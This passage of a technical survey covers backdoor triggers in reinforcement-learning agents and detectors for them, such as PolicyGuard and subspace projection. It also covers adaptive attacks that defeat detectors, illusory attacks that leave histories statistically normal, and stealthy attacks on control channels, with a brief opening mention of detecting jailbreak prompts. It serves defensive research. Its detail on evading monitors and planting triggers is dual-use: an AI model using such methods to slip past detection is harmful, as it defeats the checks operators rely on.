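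Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen suggest applying their method to other models that output probabilities, including language models. Later related work includes *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025). *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes a detector based on how a language model's loss changes with the prompt's numerical representation, which is closer to the first-order score. In a comparison averaged over 100 prompts, prompts optimised to bypass a model's safety training were more sensitive to random noise than ordinary ones.

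## Detecting backdoor triggers while the agent runs

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that a policy acquired by accident. In a *backdoor* attack, someone tampers with the training to give the policy a weakness they chose. The policy behaves normally until a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in its observations, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. People who download a policy they can't afford to train themselves take this risk, because ordinary test runs won't reveal the backdoor.

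In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents by altering as little as 0.025% of the training data, along with some of the rewards. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that the environment produces the data while the agent plays, so there is no fixed dataset to alter beforehand. A typical attacker adds a small square to some of the frames and rewards the agent for a bad action whenever the square is there.

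A single triggered step can greatly reduce an agent's return. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent starts at a fork. Going right gives 1 point once, while going left gives nothing at first and then 1 point on every later step, which is worth 99 points with $\gamma=0.99$. The trigger makes the agent go right, and it can't come back. A monitor that measured only the immediate reward would record an improvement.

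### What a trigger changes for a detector

A backdoor attacker chooses a trigger pattern first and then trains the policy to respond to it, whereas an attacker facing an untampered policy has to find a change, usually a tiny one, that misleads it. A backdoor trigger can therefore be plainly visible and needs no computation during play. It can be a white square in the corner of the screen or a sticker by the road. In two-player games, it can be a sequence of moves by the opponent, in which case the victim's observations are accurate.

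An attacker has to choose a trigger that is rare in ordinary play, since frequent failures would expose the backdoor. The defender therefore has no examples of the trigger, but an anomaly detector should catch it more easily than a small optimised perturbation because it is improbable under clean data.

A backdoored policy has learned its response to the trigger, so it may be as confident in the bad action as it normally is in a good one. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature detector relies on the attacker having searched for an observation that makes the policy err. A backdoor attacker doesn't need to do this search, so their argument gives no reason to expect unusual curvature.

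### Removing whatever normal play doesn't contain

Bharti and colleagues don't try to recognise the trigger. The defender runs the suspect policy in an environment that no attacker can reach, records its observations and computes their covariance matrix. The eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which clean observations vary, and they span the *safe subspace* $E$. From then on, the policy acts on the projection of each observation onto this subspace:

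$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i^\top s)\,u_i$$

Suppose an observation is a pair of numbers, and the second is always 0 in clean play. The projection sets the second number back to 0, so it removes a trigger that turns (3, 0) into (3, 5) but does not change one that turns (3, 0) into (5, 0).

The guarantee assumes that the trigger $f$ lies entirely outside $E$. Then $\mathrm{Proj}_E(s+f)=\mathrm{Proj}_E(s)$, and the only loss comes from the projection itself. With high probability,

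$$V^*-V\ \le\ \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i}\;+\;\epsilon.$$

$V^*$ is the best achievable value without triggers, and $V$ is the value of the defended policy with them. The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of clean play in the discarded directions, and $L$ limits how fast the action distribution can change with the observation. The error $\epsilon$ shrinks as the number of clean samples grows. The proof also assumes that triggered observations have a bounded average size. Like the bound by Zhang and colleagues, this one has a very large constant ($10{,}000\,L$ with $\gamma=0.99$), so it is useful only if the discarded variance is almost zero. Bharti and colleagues therefore kept about 20,000 of the 28,224 directions in Breakout.

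In tests by Bharti's team, projection restored the normal score in Breakout, where the trigger was a 6 × 6 square, and in a version of Boxing where the agent reads the console's memory. When Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) retested it in *BehaviorGuard*, projection raised the Breakout return from 33 to 221 with the trigger present but cut it from 445 to 212 without the trigger. Too little clean data may be one cause. In their timing test, Yu's team ran 10 clean episodes of at most 2,000 steps each for projection, whereas Bharti's team used up to about 37,000 samples.

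A more basic problem is that a trigger can be rare without leaving the safe subspace. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used a missing tile in Breakout's wall as the trigger. The gap looks like normal Breakout, but the game's mechanics make it practically impossible. The projection left the gap in place, and the agent's performance didn't recover.

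Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured this limit on a controller for mobile phone networks. They also added an alarm that goes off when the part removed by the projection is larger than in 99% of clean observations. The AUC was 0.98 to 1.00 and the controller recovered fully when they confined the triggers to directions outside the safe subspace. When they used the triggers as an attacker would make them, the AUC for three of the four attacks fell to between 0.52 and 0.62, and the controller recovered at most 22% of its lost return. Some triggered observations scored lower than clean ones because the trigger reduced the part outside the subspace.

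Vyas and colleagues looked for the trigger in the policy's activations instead. Their detector learns the normal activation range of 64 hidden units and counts how many activations fall outside it. In a grid world where the trigger was a cross of lava squares, it flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones. These results are for the best of nine detectors, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds, and a defender without triggered episodes couldn't have known which one to pick.

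### How PolicyGuard scores a step

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) evaluates each observation together with the action the agent took. A Pong frame with the ball near the top may be normal, and so may a downward move, but the two seldom occur together in good play. AD³ can't detect that mismatch because it monitors only the sequence of actions. PolicyGuard doesn't need the policy's weights or its action probabilities.

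The detector learns from 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps. One network compresses each observation, and a recurrent network combines the compressed observation with the action and all earlier steps to produce a vector $h_t$ that describes the situation at step $t$. A Gaussian process then learns to predict the episode's final reward from these vectors.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Inputs that are similar according to a measure called the *kernel* tend to have similar outputs. Given some data, a Gaussian process predicts the output for any new input and gives a variance for that prediction. The variance is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

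PolicyGuard ignores the prediction and uses the variance as its detection score. To keep the computation manageable, the Gaussian process summarises the clean data with a limited number of *inducing points* $z_1,\dots,z_M$, whose positions it learns. For one kernel, the score is

$$U=k(h_t,h_t)-\mathbf k^\top K^{-1}\mathbf k+\mathbf k^\top K^{-1}\Sigma K^{-1}\mathbf k,\qquad k(h,h')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

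The vector $\mathbf k$ holds the similarities between $h_t$ and the inducing points, $K$ holds the similarities among those points, and $\Sigma$ is the remaining uncertainty at them. The length $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades.

With a single inducing point and $\Sigma=0.02$, the formula reduces to $U=1-0.98\,k^2$. A step $0.1\ell$ from the point scores 0.03, and a step $2\ell$ away scores 0.98. PolicyGuard is thus an anomaly detector that measures distance in a learned description of the agent's behaviour rather than in pixels.

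The full model adds a second kernel that compares whole episodes, but during play the episode isn't over. PolicyGuard therefore attaches endings from recorded clean episodes to the steps so far, computes the variance for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. Accuracy dropped with fewer than 64 endings. The recurrent network processes steps forwards in time, so the attached endings can affect only the episode part of the score.

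Guo and Huang also offer a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected score than clean ones. It assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the inducing points, which is most of what a user would want it to show. The proof also infers that $\mathbf k^\top K^{-1}\mathbf k$ must be smaller because the similarities are smaller, but this can fail when $K^{-1}$ has negative entries. The case for PolicyGuard therefore depends on its experiments.

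### Results in seven games

In the three Atari games, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, the trigger was a 3 × 3 patch of random pixels in a corner. In four two-player games between simulated robots, it was a series of moves by the opponent. Guo and Huang also tested *hard-coded* backdoors, in which an if-statement switches to a separate, failing policy when the trigger appears.

PolicyGuard was compared with five other methods. STRIP perturbs the input and treats an unusually stable output as a sign of a trigger, and SCALE-UP checks whether the output stays the same when it rescales the input. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. PolicyCleanse searches for opponent behaviour that makes the agent's rewards collapse. SHINE can identify triggered steps only after the episode has ended. The table gives the average AUC for each group of games.

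| Detector | Pixel trigger, learned backdoor | Opponent trigger, learned backdoor | Pixel trigger, hard-coded | Opponent trigger, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| Neural Cleanse (a black-box variant for hard-coded backdoors) | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
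| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

STRIP outperformed PolicyGuard on ordinary pixel triggers but needs the policy's action probabilities. For learned backdoors, PolicyGuard's AUC ranged from 0.766 in a race between ant-like robots to 0.896 in the blocking game. SHINE did slightly better in the race. The PolicyGuard paper didn't test projection, which it describes as inapplicable to its setting.

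Four of the methods fell to chance on hard-coded backdoors. Guo and Huang say this is because there was no learned backdoor for them to find. STRIP may have failed for a simpler reason. If the backdoor's if-statement requires an exact match, any perturbation of the patch switches the backdoor off, and the output then varies as it would on a clean frame.

The timing of the triggered steps may have inflated the results. In the paper, the trigger starts with probability 0.2 at each step, so it appears after five steps on average, and the test uses only the first four steps after that. If the test episodes followed this rule, nearly all the triggered examples came from the first 25 steps. The paper doesn't report whether the clean examples were equally early. PolicyGuard's score depends on the episode so far and could drift even without a trigger, so a difference in timing alone could make the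 two groups score differently. Mittag and colleagues found the same flaw in other tests.

### From score to alarm

Guo and Huang give no rule for setting the threshold. They report true-positive rates of 75% in Pong and 80% in Breakout against Q-Incept, a newer backdoor attack, with false-positive rates of about 10%. For an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second, that is about 90 false alarms a minute.

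A detector's threshold can be set using clean runs alone. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for robot policies that follow written instructions. Like DEXTER+C, the detector sets the threshold for one of its two scores near the highest peaks that score reaches in clean runs. Against three backdoors, it caught 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs, with false alarms in 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of clean runs. PolicyGuard's users could set a threshold the same way, but its AUC is near 0.86, so a threshold that strict would probably miss many triggered steps.

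PolicyGuard has no built-in response to an alarm. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action or adding an existing repair method. They found that backdoored agents usually need at least 7 bad steps in a row to fail in Atari games and 10 in the robot games, so they scored only the first 4 of those steps. Seven steps last just under half a second, so a system could wait for a second or third alarm before acting, but not much longer.

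BehaviorGuard monitors the agent's action probabilities and intervenes after five abnormal steps in a row. Half the time, it replaces the agent's action with the most common action at that point in clean episodes. In Breakout, this raised the return with the trigger present from 33 to 518. That is surprisingly good, since the replacement doesn't depend on what is on the screen, but the method would probably work less well in a game that unfolds differently each time.

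### A trigger designed to look normal

Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard against an attacker who designed the trigger to get a low score from it. After they updated the detector, its AUC in Breakout was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary trigger.

The first explanation is that the trigger overfitted to the old detector, so its disguise didn't carry over to the new one. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the old detector's AUC on the same trigger. Overfitting is a good explanation if the trigger evaded the old detector but not the new one, but if the old detector also scored about 0.84, the attacker's search had failed.

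Even if the explanation is right, the defender's timing deserves more credit than the detector. A backdoor attacker has to release the policy before the defender fits a detector to its clean behaviour. A competent attacker would therefore expect a detector they haven't seen, and would look for a trigger that seems normal to many versions of PolicyGuard instead of one. The result shows that, in one game, a disguise made for one version gave little protection against the next, which is almost no evidence of how PolicyGuard would perform against that attacker.

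The second explanation would also apply to such an attacker. PolicyGuard's score includes the agent's action, and a bad action changes what the agent observes next, so the episode should soon look abnormal even if the trigger doesn't. But if this test also used only the first four triggered steps, there was little time for that to happen. In Breakout, for example, it is often normal for the paddle to stay still for a quarter of a second. If later observations revealed the backdoor, the AUC should rise from the first triggered step to the fourth, but the paper doesn't report the AUC for each step.

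Results from two of the robot games give some support to the second explanation. In these games, the attacker tried to make the victim's bad actions themselves look normal. The backdoor worked only when the attacker tampered with more than 40% of the training, twice the usual share. The agent then also played worse without the trigger, and its scores with the trigger rose well above normal.

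## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most published detection rates for agents come from attacks that ignored the detector. Such a rate describes where one search procedure tends to stop, and an attacker is free to use another. An attacker who knows the detector needs only one observation that misleads the policy and also scores as normal. For a single decision, the problem is

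$$\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ Q\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\tilde s)<\tau,$$

where $\pi(\tilde s)$ is the action the policy takes on the false observation, and $Q$ is the value of that action in the true state.

Whether an attack exists depends on two sets: the observations within the budget that lead to a harmful action, and the observations that raise no alarm. If the sets overlap anywhere, the attacker can succeed. Suppose an observation is a single whole number, the clean one is 0, and the attacker can raise it to at most 10:

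| Observation | 0 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Alarm | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attack that searches for the smallest change that works stops at 6, and one that uses its whole budget goes to 10. The detector catches both every time, so a test with these two attacks gives a true-positive rate of 100%. The detector flags four of the five harmful observations, but an informed attacker chooses 7, the one it misses. The detector therefore only raises the smallest successful change from 6 to 7, which stops an attacker with a budget of 6 but not one with a budget of 7 or more.

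### What happened in image classification

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors for image classifiers, taken from seven papers, under three assumptions: the attacker knew nothing about the detector, knew its design but not its trained weights, or knew everything about it. Even when the attacker knew nothing, six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, because this attack was stronger than the ones in the original tests. Against an attacker who knew everything, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

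One of the ten detectors retrained the classifier to recognise attacked images as an extra class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker targeted the retrained classifier directly, every attack succeeded, and the attacker had to increase the average change to the image by only 10%. Detectors that relied on an additional network or extra layers were the least effective.

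Another detector modelled the normal activations of the last hidden layer, much as Pintor's team did for its driving agent. It made informed attacks on MNIST noticeably harder. But on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the attacked image looked *more* normal than the original 80% of the time, even when the attacker didn't try to hide it. Pintor's team tested its activation detectors on lists of vehicle positions and speeds, so their high scores may not carry over to an agent that works from images.

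The most effective of the ten detectors, like one of those compared with visual foresight, checked whether the network's answer varied under dropout. The first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own objective, which was badly suited to gradient descent. They rewrote it to average over many random versions of the network, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

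Keeping the detector's weights secret added little protection. Against the dropout detector, attacks computed on a separately trained copy worked 90% of the time on MNIST, and 98% of the time with slightly larger changes to the images.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all with existing tools. Almost all the papers proposing these defences had included an adaptive attack, but the attacks were too weak.

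Some defences had seemed robust partly because the original attacks on them were weak. One defence combined several networks and kept 48% accuracy under the original attack, which took ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack a few times and using a different kind of search reduced it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected another defence to hold, but the original attack had wasted part of its budget on fooling detectors that had no influence on the result. Correcting this reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

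### Imitating a normal input

The odds-ratio test of Roth and colleagues, which later performed badly on Atari agents, was also among the thirteen. It resembles the number example. It gives a high score when noise easily changes the network's answer or when the network is unusually confident. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the smallest change that works, so noise easily changes the resulting answer. Projected gradient descent changes the image as much as the limit allows, which makes the network overconfident. The test catches both attacks, but it passes an altered image with ordinary confidence and resistance to noise.

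Feature matching alters an image so that the network's internal values or outputs $h(s)$ resemble those of a clean input that already leads to the attacker's desired decision. If a detector computes its score only from $h(s)$, so that $D(s)=g(h(s))$, matching $h$ also matches the score. The odds-ratio test had a claimed detection rate of about 71%. Feature matching cut it to 17%, and a version that also matched the outputs under noise cut it to zero, below the test's false-positive rate. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen later tried feature matching on the curvature detector.

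An attacker targeting an agent can find clean inputs to imitate in ordinary play. Every frame on which a Pong agent chose to move down provides an example of the network's internal values during a normal decision to move down. Imitating clean inputs worked poorly against the curvature score, which also depends on how the outputs change around an observation. But Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen describe matching the outputs only at the altered observation. The attack that finally defeated the odds-ratio test also matched them at the noisy points, and their paper reports no equivalent attack on the curvature score.

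One of the thirteen defences, for speech recognition, is closer to the problem of detecting attacks over time. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tried an attack meant to make the two transcripts agree, but the attack often failed, even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. This was a sign that the attack was faulty, because an attacker with no limit can drown out the original completely. Tramèr and colleagues implemented nearly the same idea and succeeded every time. The median size of the change rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

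This weakens the assumption behind visual foresight that consistency over time is hard to forge. The result may not carry over to agents, because the speech attacker had the whole recording in advance. An agent's attacker has to alter frames as they arrive, and later frames depend on what the agent has already done.

### A strong detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that detecting attacked images is not much easier than classifying them correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the original image was.

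In his definition, a classifier with a detector handles an image robustly at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly without an alarm and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either raises an alarm or still gives the correct label. Suppose it fails to do this for a share $\beta$ of images. Then one can build a classifier that never raises alarms and fails on at most a share $\beta$ of images when the attacker's budget is $\varepsilon/2$. It works as follows:

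1. Run the original system on the image received. If there is no alarm, keep the label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the one received for an image that raises no alarm, and use the label of that image.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The attacker moved the clean image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the clean image lies within the search area. The clean image raises no alarm, so the search always finds at least one image that raises none. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from the received image and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ from the clean one. Within that distance, the original system gives the correct label whenever it raises no alarm, so it labels the found image correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many.

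The new classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long. But it needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim of robust detection deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at half the budget.

He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One had been tested against an adaptive attack. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 were at most 19% missed attacks, at most 20% false alarms and 5% ordinary errors, for changes of up to 4 in the $L_2$ norm. Even if these failures never overlap, the system handles at least $100-19-20-5=56\%$ of images robustly. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy under changes of up to 2, compared with 10% for the best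 known classifier.

Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. The odds-ratio test was one of the two detectors with plausible claims, since its claim implied 66% accuracy, below the best classifier's 79%. Yet the adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

### From one image to a sequence of decisions

Tramèr's theorem concerns single classifications. It extends easily to a single decision by an agent if the action the agent takes on the clean observation is treated as the correct label. Extending it to a whole episode is harder.

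If the detector has memory, the search has to cover entire histories of observations instead of single ones. The triangle inequality still applies to each frame. As long as the agent takes its normal action at every step, the game continues as it would have without the attack. The argument therefore seems to hold for a deterministic policy whose detector makes no mistakes during the episode.

A detector's mistakes accumulate over an episode. Under Tramèr's definition, a false alarm on a clean input is a failure. If false alarms were independent, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per step would avoid them in only about 4 of every 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The theorem would then imply almost nothing about the agent's robustness. A useful version would have to assume a detector that rarely fails in a whole episode.

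The argument also fails if the detector guarantees only that undetected attacks do little harm to the return. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle safely on either side. The detector might fail to flag false observations that make it go left instead of right, since the change does not lower the return. But the constructed policy searches for a history again at every step, so it could find one that leads left and then one that leads right, and steer the robot into the obstacle. To repair the proof, one would have to make successive searches agree and show that a suitable history always exists.

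The theorem also requires the attacker's budget to be a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, violates this inequality. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to patches, and the same problem would arise with the square triggers used in backdoor attacks.

### What a fair test for an agent requires

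*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker must be allowed to respond to the new version. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes tests against unaware attackers as "of very limited utility", because withstanding such attackers is a bare minimum.

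An agent's defence includes the detection threshold, any information the detector stores from earlier steps, and the response to an alarm. The response is easy to overlook. For example, Xiong's team tried to avoid triggering the alarm but aimed its attack at the denoiser, which runs only after an alarm.

When a defence uses random numbers, the attack should average over many draws at every step. Tramèr and colleagues found one evaluation that had instead averaged the results of several separate attacks. Averaging the results rarely helps, because each attack may already have failed.

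Testers should also try several attack objectives, since one failed attack may reflect a poor objective, as in the dropout case. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends taking the most damaging attack for each input. If two attacks each defeat a defence on a different half of the inputs, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who picks the right one for each input always succeeds. An agent's returns vary by chance, however, so the lowest return across several attacks will look bad even if none of them had any effect. Testers can avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of episodes and measuring its damage on another.

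Detection rates are of little use without a measure of how much return the agent loses. Suppose one attack lowers a Pong agent's return by 20 points but triggers an alarm in 90% of games, while another lowers it by 8 points and triggers an alarm in 5%. If an alarm prevents all the damage, the agent loses an average of 2 points per game to the first attack and 7.6 to the second. A test that included only the first attack would make the detector look much better than it is.

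The attacker should also plan over many steps. A learned adversary can do this by training against the agent and the detector together, with a penalty for each alarm. It should see the detector's running score. Against CUSUM, for example, it could then attack when the sum is low and wait when the sum approaches the threshold.

An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is probably poorly optimised if it does less harm than one designed without that knowledge, as often happened in the tests by Xiong's team. Tramèr and colleagues consider even similar results a warning sign, because knowing the defence should almost always help the attacker substantially.

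The table applies these requirements to four detectors whose designers tried an adaptive attack.

| Requirement | Predicting teammates' actions (Kazari's team, 2023) | Detection and denoising (Xiong's team) | Curvature (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen) | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the whole defence | Yes | Yes, but the objective didn't fit the response to alarms | Yes | No, only an earlier version |
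| Averaging over randomness | Partly, through training | Not reported | Yes for the first-order score; the second-order score isn't random | Not reported |
| Several objectives | One described | Four | Two | One per game |
| Loss of return | Measured | Measured | Used only to limit the choice of settings | Measured in the robot games |
| Planning over many steps | Yes | In two of four attacks | No | Unclear |
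| At least as strong as the unaware attack | Harder to detect, but usually less harmful | No, in 23 of 40 cases | Yes for adaptive Carlini-Wagner; no for feature matching in three games | Slightly harder to detect in Breakout |

The test by Kazari's team is the most demanding of the four in one important respect, because its attacker learned from whole episodes to balance damage against detection. It also revealed the clearest failure, in the food-gathering game. The other detectors might have similar weaknesses that their tests were not designed to reveal. An obvious next step for the curvature detector would be to test it against an adversary that learns when a low-scoring perturbation is worth using.

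The published tests of the following methods used only attacks designed without knowledge of the defense: visual foresight, AD³, MLAH, the driving agent's activation detectors, and the repair method based on stored experience.

Attacks can also become harder to detect without targeting a detector. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate each perturbation from the history of the episode. The training objective rewarded misleading actions and small changes, and apparently did not include the detectors. On attacked frames from Pong, Seaquest and Qbert, two image detectors flagged 77% to 87% of the FGSM frames but only 35% to 47% of the frames from the new attack. He and colleagues report no false-positive rates, so even the lower detection rates could be no better than chance.

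## Attacks that leave little or no statistical trace

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied how well the best possible detector could do. They found that an attacker with enough control over the observations can sometimes do great harm while keeping everything the agent observes statistically normal.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

A detector works from a history $h=(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots)$ of observations and actions. Let $P_0(h)$ be the probability of that history when nobody interferes, and $P_1(h)$ its probability under a particular attack. The detector has to decide which of the two distributions produced the history. By the Neyman-Pearson theorem, the best detector at any given false-positive rate raises an alarm when this score is large:

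$$D(h)=\ln\frac{P_1(h)}{P_0(h)}=\sum_t\ln\frac{P_1(o_t\,|\,h_{<t})}{P_0(o_t\,|\,h_{<t})}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that came before $o_t$. The probabilities of the agent's actions cancel because the agent responds to a given history in the same way whether or not that history is genuine. The score therefore depends only on how plausibly each observation follows from the earlier observations and actions, which is roughly what the forecasting detectors check. A real detector can only approximate this score, since $P_1$ depends on an attack that the defender hasn't seen.

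Franzmeyer and colleagues define an *ε-illusory attack* as one that minimises the agent's return subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)=\sum_h P_0(h)\ln\frac{P_0(h)}{P_1(h)}\le\epsilon.$$

This $\epsilon$ limits the KL divergence between the distributions of normal and attacked histories and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. If $\epsilon$ is zero, every history is equally likely with or without the attack, which is then called a *perfect illusory attack*.

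A small perturbation can cause a large divergence between the distributions of clean and altered observations. Suppose a sensor reports only whole numbers and an attacker adds 0.001 to each reading. None of the altered readings could occur in clean play, so a simple check would catch them all. Replacing a reading of 20 with 25 is a much bigger change, but it may be impossible to detect if both readings are common.

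### A false report with the right frequencies

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate a perfect illusory attack with a one-step task. The task starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. Without an attacker, the expected return is 1. If the attacker always misreports the state, the return falls to 0, but the agent then observes A in two thirds of the episodes instead of one third, so anyone counting the observations would notice the change within a few dozen episodes.

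The illusory attacker always reports A as B, but reports B as A only half the time. If no reward is negative, the returns in the example imply a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and 0 for a wrong action.

| True state | Reported state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent still observes A in one third of the episodes and B in two thirds, but its expected return is now $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac16$.

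No detector that uses only the observations and actions can distinguish histories under this attack from clean ones. A detector is a set $R$ of histories that trigger an alarm. Its true-positive rate is $P_1(R)$ and its false-positive rate is $P_0(R)$, and these are equal when attacked and clean histories have the same distribution. The paper states that both kinds of error then have probability 1/2, but the false-positive rate can take any value, and the true-positive rate will equal it. For example, a detector that flags 3% of clean histories will also flag 3% of attacked ones. This applies to forecasts, autoencoders, activation monitors, action patterns and curvature scores, because they all compute their scores from the same history.

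An agent may be able to withstand an attack that no one can detect. In the example, an agent that ignored the report and always chose the action for A would earn $\tfrac13\times2=\tfrac23$ whatever the attacker did. That is less than the normal return of 1, but four times what the trusting agent earns under attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack. In their example, the same two moves succeed from either starting point, so an agent that always makes those moves doesn't need observations.

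### How much a small divergence can hide

When the divergence is small but not zero, *Pinsker's inequality* limits how well any detector can do:

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\ \le\ D_{TV}(P_0,P_1)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can assign to the same set. If the divergence is 0.02, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 3% can catch at most 13% of attacked episodes.

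A sharper limit, which Franzmeyer and colleagues also cite, compares the two error rates directly:

$$\text{FPR}\,\ln\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}+(1-\text{FPR})\ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)$$

With the same divergence and a false-positive rate of 3%, the detector can catch at most about 7.7% of attacked episodes. These limits are only upper bounds. A large divergence means that a good detector may exist, but a particular detector can still miss the attack.

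Divergence adds up across independent episodes. A divergence of 0.02 per episode reaches 1 after 50 episodes, and Pinsker's limit on the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates rises to about 0.71. Some attacks come close to that limit. Suppose an attacker produces normal histories in 98% of episodes and shows the agent an observation that is impossible without an attack in the other 2%. The divergence is $-\ln0.98\approx0.02$ per episode. A detector that recognises the impossible observation never raises a false alarm and catches the attacker within 50 episodes with probability $1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$.

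An attacker who accepts a small statistical divergence can do more harm, but only for a limited time. In the one-step task, misreporting B 60% of the time instead of 50% lowers the return from 0.167 to 0.133, at a divergence of about 0.0095 per episode. To keep the total divergence at 0.02 over 50 episodes, the attacker could misreport B only about 52% of the time, which would give a return of 0.16. The more episodes the defender can collect, the closer the attacker has to stay to the perfect illusory attack. Even that attack removes five sixths of the return, and it can continue indefinitely.

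### Attacks on the agent's controls

Measuring detectability by divergence predates illusory attacks. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studied attackers who replace the agent's chosen action. The agent observes the true state but not the altered action.

They treat detection as a problem of *quickest change detection*, in which the defender wants to notice a change soon after it begins while keeping false alarms rare. If false alarms must be at least $\bar T$ steps apart on average, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is roughly

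$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\bar T}{I},\qquad I=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\text{attack}}(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\big].$$

$I$ is the *information rate*, the average evidence each new state provides against the attacker. The formula is accurate when $\bar T$ is very large, and CUSUM reaches this limit if it sums the correct log-likelihood ratios.

For example, an agent might make 15 decisions a second under an attack with an information rate of 0.01. If the operator tolerates one false alarm an hour, $\bar T$ is 54,000 and the delay is about 1,090 decisions, or 73 seconds. Tolerating only one false alarm a year raises the delay to about 133 seconds. A detector that accumulates evidence can therefore have extremely few false alarms with only a modest increase in delay, provided it has an accurate model of both normal play and the attack.

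Russo and Proutiere argue that limiting the size of an attack doesn't make it stealthy, because the limit ignores how the system normally behaves. They tested two attacks on an agent that ordered stock for a warehouse with unpredictable demand. One could change each order by at most three units, and the other was designed to have a low information rate. Both reduced the agent's performance by a similar amount, but the optimal CUSUM detector took about three times as long to detect the second. The second attack chose its changes at random, much as the illusory attacker misreports B only half the time. Random demand helps to hide such changes, since an unusually busy day could also cause a low stock level.

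An attacker who controls only the actions can't do harm with an information rate of zero, because the states and chosen actions would then follow the same distribution as without an attack, and in this model the reward depends only on them. An illusory attacker avoids this constraint because the agent no longer observes the true state.

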